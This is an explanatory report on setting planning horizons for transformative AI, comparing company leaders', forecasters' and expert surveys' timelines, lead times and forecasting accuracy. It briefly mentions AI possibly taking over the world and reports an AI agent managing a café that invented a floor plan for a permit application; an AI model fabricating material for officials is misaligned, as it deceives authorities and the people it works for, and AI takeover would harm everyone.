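# Choosing a planning horizon for transformative AI when company leaders and experts disagree

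## What is a planning horizon, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A planning horizon is the span of years within which a plan must work and its investments must pay off. Choosing one for artificial intelligence is hard because informed people disagree by decades about when AI will change society on a large scale. Some leaders of AI companies expect systems that match or surpass people within a few years, while the median expert on a large forecasting panel in spring 2026 put the date near 2050. Governments, research funders, companies and individuals have to commit money and working years before anyone knows who is right.

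Suppose a ministry can afford only one programme of AI safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A two-year programme would hire existing specialists to test the systems now on sale and write an emergency plan. It could start within months, but much of its output would be out of date by the time it ended. A ten-year programme would pay for doctoral posts and a new institute, and most of the benefit would come after the first five years. If AI transforms society in 2029, the institute will have trained almost nobody in time. If that happens in 2045, the two-year programme will have tested products that are long obsolete, and the country will be short of experts.

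The ministry needs a view about dates. But even if it knew that transformative AI would arrive in 2034, it would still have to ask how much harm each programme could prevent and how long the institute needs to become useful, since five years would be soon enough and eight would not. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord compares planning for advanced AI to the position of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The volcano probably won't erupt, but the mayor would be reckless to plan only for that outcome.

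A forecast is a belief about when something will happen, and a planning horizon is a decision based on that forecast, lead times and the stakes. People who share a forecast can reasonably choose different horizons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

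### What the dates are dates of

Three terms recur in forecasts about AI, and they mark different events.

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky proposed this definition in 2016, and forecasters often make it measurable by using a criterion such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord uses a looser threshold, which is AI that could take over the world if its goals were badly out of line with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

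*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, though sources differ on how much work and which people. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a term from surveys in which AI researchers estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour. A planner who used one of those dates without checking what the researchers were asked could be off by 69 years, even without any real disagreement about AI.

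People also confuse the date a system first exists with the date its effects appear. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it) from when it is used in widely available products and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be shorter. A ministry worried about cyberattacks should plan around the date when the capability exists, because attackers can use it before the economy adapts. A ministry that plans retraining for office workers can watch the labour market and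 will probably have more notice.

### A timeline is a distribution

A timeline is better understood as a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached than as a single date, though people in the field talk of having "short timelines" or "long timelines" as if it were one. The distribution gives the probability of reaching the milestone by 2030, by 2040, or never. The median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%, is only one point on the curve, so two people can share a median even if one thinks the milestone is quite possible next year and the other finds that absurd.

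Ord's Forethought essay uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo had a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, four years away. His 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Most people who heard "four years" would have thought he meant three to five.

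In the same distribution, 28% of the probability fell in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have ignored the other 65%, including the 28% that fell before that term began.

The expert panel's figures need a little arithmetic before a planner can use them in this way. The panel, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at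 least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel would reach that agreement at some point, panelists gave a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Those last three numbers are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The unconditional probability for a given year is the conditional probability multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

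| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Outright |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% |

Another 20% falls between 2066 and 2099, and the remaining 20% is the chance that the panel doesn't agree this century that AGI exists.

"The median expert says 2050" is a poor summary for two reasons. It omits a one-in-five chance before 2040, about the same as the chance of Ord's volcano. And 2050 is not the outright median, because the probability by that year is only 40%. An outright 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts the outright median around 2057. Although this is later than the headline date, the chance of an arrival before 2040 is a reason to pay attention sooner.

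All of this is approximate, because the product of two medians doesn't always equal the median of the products. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The second gives 80% and 10%, and the third gives 95% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the members' overall probabilities of AGI by 2039 are 12.5%, 8% and 57%, so the true median is 12.5%. The product of the medians is too high here, but with other answers it could be too low. Calculating the exact median would require multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median of the results.

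The dates also describe a typical expert's view better than expert opinion as a whole. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. That result covers all the questions the panel had answered by then, not specifically the date of AGI. If the split is similar for AGI, pooling the whole panel's forecasts would give a wider spread than 2039 to 2065, with more probability on both early and late dates. The forecasts are also for the year in which most panelists *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than the year it arrives.

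### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it in effect. *Rethinking adaptation for a 4°C world* (Stafford Smith, Horrocks and colleagues, 2011) offers a useful scheme from climate adaptation. It adds lead time to "consequence time", the period over which a decision's results play out, and calls the sum the decision's lifetime. Choosing a wheat variety for this season has a short lead time and a short consequence time, since the farmer can choose again next year. Breeding a new variety has a long lead time but a short consequence time. A new suburb takes years to plan and then stays in place for generations. The paper concludes that short-lived decisions can mostly wait until the climate has visibly changed, whereas long-lived ones must allow for future change from the start.

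The ministry's two-year testing contract is like the choice of wheat, and its institute is like the suburb. The comparison is imperfect because warming is gradual, and a sea wall built a little late still keeps out some water. Transformative AI might arrive quickly enough to make a half-finished programme largely useless, which is why Ord wants most plans to produce their benefits before it arrives.

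In his Forethought essay, Ord estimates how much the danger reduces the value of writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, from planning it to waiting for people to read it and act, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If a late book is worth nothing and a timely one keeps its full value, the project's expected value is 80% of what it would have been with no deadline. Ord once thought there was no time left to write another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He adds that direct work on AI safety may do more good now, while few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing late.

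The same calculation for the ministry depends heavily on whose distribution it uses. A ten-year programme that starts in January 2027 ends in December 2036. On the panel's figures, the chance that AGI arrives by then is below 20%, since 20% is its figure for 2039. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a November post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. By contrast, its forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. If they are right, the institute could be overtaken in its first year. In their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had put even odds on a lesser milestone, an AI that replaces a company's human researchers, before 2029.

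Most lead times can't change as fast as forecasts can. A doctorate takes years, whatever forecasts were published in November. So a plan based on one month's median forecast may be wrong by the next quarter, with no way to recover the years already committed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the November update seriously and concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without the crucial events.

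Sometimes a planner can ignore the distant part of a forecast. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like warehouses and supply chains, distinguishes a *decision horizon* from a *forecast horizon*. Sethi and Chutani (2024), in *Forecast and decision horizons in a commodity trading model*, study a trader who buys and sells a stored commodity. Under certain conditions, the trader can find the best trades for an initial period (the decision horizon) from price forecasts that run only up to some later date (the forecast horizon), because prices beyond that date don't affect those initial trades. Similarly, if the ministry would spend next year's money the same way whether AGI came in 2045 or 2065, it can set aside the experts' disagreement over those dates for now. Such a cut-off may not exist for AI policy. In the trading model, it comes from upper and lower limits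 on how much stock the trader can hold, and a ministry deciding whether to found an institute has no obvious equivalent.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, as a casino can from the construction of a roulette wheel or an insurer can from records of past fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody has a sound basis for calculating the odds.

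*Deep uncertainty* is a wider idea. It means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. All three apply to the arrival of AGI. There are no past arrivals to count, and Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk. The panel's 20% by 2039 is therefore a summary of opinion, without the record of past cases that would support an insurer's 20%.

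A planner can always average competing forecasts into a single distribution and treat the matter as ordinary risk, but the result depends on the weight given to each forecast. Suppose one adviser puts 95% on AGI by 2039 and another follows the panel's 20%. A ministry that gives the confident adviser a tenth of the weight gets 27.5%, and one that splits the weight evenly gets 57.5%. Those figures could easily lead to different budgets, and the advisers would dispute the choice of weights. Averaging is still worth doing, and Ord says that one could do a lot worse than to mix the distributions of three well-known forecasters who disagree. But a planner should check whether different weights would change the decision.

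A minister still can't justify picking the most convenient date just because some expert finds it credible. Waiting for the experts to agree is also of little use. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only the bluntest measures could take effect soon enough to help.

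## When do company leaders, researchers and forecasters expect transformative AI?

Leaders of AI companies mostly name dates between 2027 and 2030. Forecasts on a large public forecasting site give the early 2030s, and surveys of experts give the 2040s or 2050. These forecasts don't all predict the same event, and some are much older than others. The table gives each group's latest dated statement, along with the 2023 researcher survey for comparison. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and an "intelligence explosion" is a runaway process in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI.

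| Who | When | What the date refers to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Models that perform like Nobel laureates in several fields | One to two years away |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | An AI system that does AI research itself | March 2028 (a target) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | AGI | 2029 or 2030 |
| The forecasters behind *AI 2027* | November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
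| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Early 2026 | AGI under the site's own rules | Median about 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
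| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

### Company leaders

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named the earliest dates. He wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, and in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. At Davos in January 2026, Sarma and colleagues report, he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields in one to two years, that is, by January 2028 at the latest. He expects this to come from a feedback loop in which models that are good at coding and research help produce the next generation of models. A system could meet his description inside Anthropic without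 being on sale or able to do most people's jobs.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of building an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the target in October 2025 and conceded that the company might miss it. An automated AI researcher is narrower than AGI, since it needn't be able to practise law or run a shop, but it might build AGI soon afterwards.

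Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that he expected AGI in 2029 or 2030. He has long used the term to mean a system with all human cognitive abilities. That is a more demanding standard than Amodei's, so the two may disagree less than their dates suggest. All three companies gain when investors believe transformative AI will arrive early, though their leaders also see new models months before outsiders do.

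### Individual forecasters and forecasting sites

The *AI 2027* team revised its dates on 10 November 2026. The main milestone in its post is the "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without any AI. All the team's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. Team member Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030.

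Other close observers have also changed their forecasts, though not always by as much. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. In March, Christiano had written that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

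The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a wider range of dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap" between AGI and AI actually doing half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Adding the two medians suggests that AI would be doing half of those jobs by roughly 2044, although medians don't strictly add.

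On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has to define AGI with rules that a judge could apply. Sarma and colleagues point out that this narrows the definition and probably makes the date earlier than it would be under a broader one.

### The expert panel

Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the experts in LEAP, to members of the public, and to superforecasters, who have top records in tournaments that score short-range probability forecasts. The survey round that produced the AGI dates ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. This implies that superforecasters put the overall chance of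 AGI by 2047 at about 40%.

The wait for most panelists to agree could add years to these dates. If a company built a qualifying system in 2038 and started selling it in 2039, but the doubters on the panel wanted two years of results from real workplaces, the correct answer would be 2041. Agreement may come slowly because people apply the term AGI so differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 thought AGI already existed. An earlier LEAP result caused similar confusion. *Introducing LEAP* said the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked panelists to predict what other panelists would say.

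Another question in the spring wave comes closer to measuring expectations of transformative AI. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Superforecasters gave it 31.5%.

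These figures are well above the rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that follows from the same experts' AGI answers. Part of the difference arises because the 35% is a mean, which a minority with high numbers can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. But AI could also change the world without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, for example by transforming science while falling short in a few office occupations. A ministry that cares about how much AI changes the world would do better to start from the 35%.

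### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The median date for HLMI, the milestone defined by tasks, was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, which was conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that for the latest survey the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. They think the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the organisers found names.

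When the organisers asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. A gap in this direction, which also appeared in 2023, is very odd, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the occupation question asked only when machines *could be built* to do the work, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as including economic deployment. The organisers are unsure of the reason. Different people answered the two questions, and "every occupation" may bring surgeons and plumbers to mind more readily than "every task" does.

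A smaller change of wording also moves the dates, by about two decades in the case of HLMI. The organisers asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and asked others for the probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Respondents asked to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability 20 years ahead gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for 40 years ahead.

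The distributions behind the headline dates are also wide. In the curve behind the 2047 date, HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and reaches 80% only by 2110. Adamczewski prefers to merge the task and occupation answers, and gets 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. In his merged result, a quarter of the experts gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Adamczewski has very low confidence that his method of combining the answers improves on the older one, so a planner shouldn't treat 2073 as a correction of 2047. His work does show that a survey's headline date depends heavily on how the answers are analyzed.

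### How much do definitions explain?

Differing definitions explain a good deal of the disagreement between forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which forecasters gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, 12 years earlier than AI researchers' latest median for what was also called HLMI. The forecasters' survey defined HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which left out physical work. Its participants had also chosen to enter a forecasting exercise about AI, and probably followed the subject more closely than the average published machine-learning researcher.

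Definitions sometimes cannot explain the difference, however. HLMI must cover physical tasks and be cheaper than human workers, and LEAP requires neither of AGI. Yet the researchers' date for HLMI, the harder milestone, is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI. LEAP's condition that most panelists must agree may explain some of this gap. The way answers are combined may also contribute, because the survey organisers average everyone's probabilities while LEAP reports the median answer. Adamczewski found that switching from the average to the median in the 2023 survey data made the early part of the curve later.

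Forecasts also depend on when people were asked. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared 15 forecasts under roughly one definition and found that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 had moved it earlier. The researchers who said 2042 had answered more than a year before those revisions, and the LEAP panelists had answered six months before the evidence that changed the *AI 2027* team's mind in November.

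Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three questions: whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how much AI will speed up AI research.

### Are current methods enough?

The case for early dates begins with scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as developers use more computing power and data. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and people who expect AGI soon see no reason for them to stop holding just before AGI is reached. They expect developers to make up for a shortage of human-written text with synthetic data and better training.

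Critics reply that systems of this kind will always lack abilities that human-level AI needs. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models have no model of the physical world and can't plan, so human-level AI needs a different design. Even so, he said in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is more doubtful about deep learning as a whole, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025) that AGI would probably not arrive this decade.

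Researchers can believe that AGI requires a breakthrough and still expect it soon. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% said current methods were sufficient. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% of the sample must have held both views. The survey is small, and its definition of AGI is fairly loose.

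Events since late 2025 have weakened the argument that AI still lacks essential ingredients. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI agents would stay unreliable until someone made a breakthrough, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job. Two months later programmers were handing whole projects to agents. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved any of the supposed obstacles, and more computing power, data and training had been enough.

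The remaining doubt is mostly about messy work, where a computer can't easily check the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, task length had been doubling every four months since mid-2024, and by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. These tasks have a clear test of success, which suits a training method in which developers let a model make many attempts, check the results automatically and reinforce what worked. Nobody outside the companies knows how far the resulting skill carries over to messy work.

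Experiments with real businesses suggest a large gap between how well AI handles tidy tasks and messy ones. An AI agent that managed a café in Stockholm dealt with the Swedish bureaucracy and supervised two baristas through a messaging app. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them. In two months its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin notes that most new cafés run by people also fail. He thinks models are improving at this kind of work, but he knows of no measurement of whether the gap is closing.

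In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and measured progress is widening in one respect. He compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company whose reported speed-up has shortened forecasts the most.

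LEAP's experts seem to expect the trend in task length to slow. In May 2026 METR measured a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate, and the median expert thought AI would reach 8 hours by 2030. That increase is about 1.4 doublings, which would take about half a year at one doubling every four months, or less than ten months at the older rate of one every seven months. Superforecasters gave 2028, which implies a smaller slowdown.

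### AI as a normal technology

A second dispute concerns what happens after the capability exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people and institutions keep control of AI, and that its effects arrive only as fast as organisations can change. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. A new method has to become a useful product, and people have to adopt it. Firms then have to rearrange their work around it, and faster progress at the first stage does little to shorten this last one.

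Even if a model reads medical scans better than a radiologist, a hospital still needs a regulator's approval, an insurer willing to cover mistakes, new procedures, and staff who will accept them. Sarma and colleagues group the obstacles into bottlenecks in deployment (including robotics and manufacturing), the cost of reorganising firms, and political resistance from workers and the public. People who expect these obstacles to slow adoption put economic transformation in the 2040s or later, whatever their date for AGI. They think a firm's productivity may even stagnate at first, because the firm is paying for training and reorganisation that will bring returns only years later.

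Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, no group except the AI specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year. If transformative AI is defined by a tenfold acceleration of growth, these respondents don't expect it by 2030, however capable AI becomes.

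Their opponents answer that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption, whereas a capable AI system could learn how a firm works, write the software that connects it to the firm's records and train the staff. Spending on AI already looks unusual for a young technology. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the six months before July 2026. That growth is good evidence that businesses find AI useful, but weaker evidence that they have reorganised around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue is the slow step.

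In a joint essay in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo and other members of the *AI 2027* team that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of AGI arrived. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if someone built and deployed it in the near future. So the normal-technology view is strongest as a forecast about systems that still depend on people to fit them into the economy. It is less reliable for a system that does its most important work inside the company that built it, where there are few regulators or customers to slow it down.

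### Does AI speed up AI research?

The third dispute is about that possibility, and it is the one on which the evidence changed most in 2026. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

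Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They then extended several recent trends, and most of the results put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and on what Anthropic reports about itself. If that information is misleading, most of the results will be wrong in the same direction.

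Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on how AI is accelerating R&D at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, so readers have an independent judgement from people who saw the data, but they can't repeat the assessment themselves.

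The dispute continues partly because it is unclear how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. The employees may be overestimating their gains. In a trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster. The gains may also be too recent to show up in finished models. Or research may depend on things that faster workers can't supply, above all the computing power to run experiments. Wiblin suggests that if computing power is the main limit, Anthropic could replace its entire staff with AI and only double its rate of progress. He thinks progress might equally speed up tenfold or twentyfold, and he doesn't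 think anyone knows which will happen.

Before METR's report, most forecasters thought a dramatic acceleration unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether six years of AI progress could soon fit into two, a threefold acceleration. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. METR's central figure of 1.9 is well short of threefold and covers one company.

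Where researchers work seems to affect what they expect from AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. The company researchers saw the work more closely, but they may also have had a stronger motive to believe in it.

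Erdil, a researcher who has helped to build economic models of automation, published a case in 2025 for timelines of several decades. When he and Kokotajlo talked in November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%. Despite this large gap, both estimates support preparing. Erdil is the more sceptical of the two, yet his estimate for the next two years or so is as high as the LEAP experts' rough chance of AGI by 2039.

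### "Long" timelines have become short

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out how far the meaning of "long timelines" had shifted. People who once would have said that human-level AI was many decades away, or too remote to discuss, now called themselves sceptics because they expected it in ten or twenty years. The median forecast for HLMI in surveys of researchers also shortened, from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 18 in December 2024. Wiblin, who still thinks progress could take until the mid-2030s, says even 2036 would leave incredibly little time to absorb such a shock.

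The researchers' median for automating every occupation is still near the end of the century, and the strongest critics of deep learning expect AGI in the 2050s or later. But the sceptics Toner describes expect human-level AI in 15 years, so a planner who sides with them would expect it in 2041. If the ministry's new institute takes five years to become useful, it will have ten years to work before then.

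## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been accurate so far?

Since 2022, most people's forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies tended to expect advances a little too early. Cautious forecasts have been much more accurate about economic growth and employment. This record is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because forecasters who were accurate over short periods disagree about the long run.

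### Test scores

The longest scored record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

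| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Outcomes with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone wouldn't discredit the superforecasters. But they underestimated progress in all four cases, and they gave none of the four results much more than a one-in-five chance. All four misses probably happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which makes them weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be.

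The participants were too optimistic about green technology, so their errors on AI weren't simply due to being slow to believe in new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both, although they came closer on AI.

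Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

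LEAP's panelists have made the same mistake on newer tests. In late 2025 their median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader of the post pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

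The panel's forecasts for task length were nearly reached within three weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at an 80% success rate. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged.

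Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, has scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he recalls predicting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

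Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also thought about scores in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 8% a year later, while continuing to double gives 16%. The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%.

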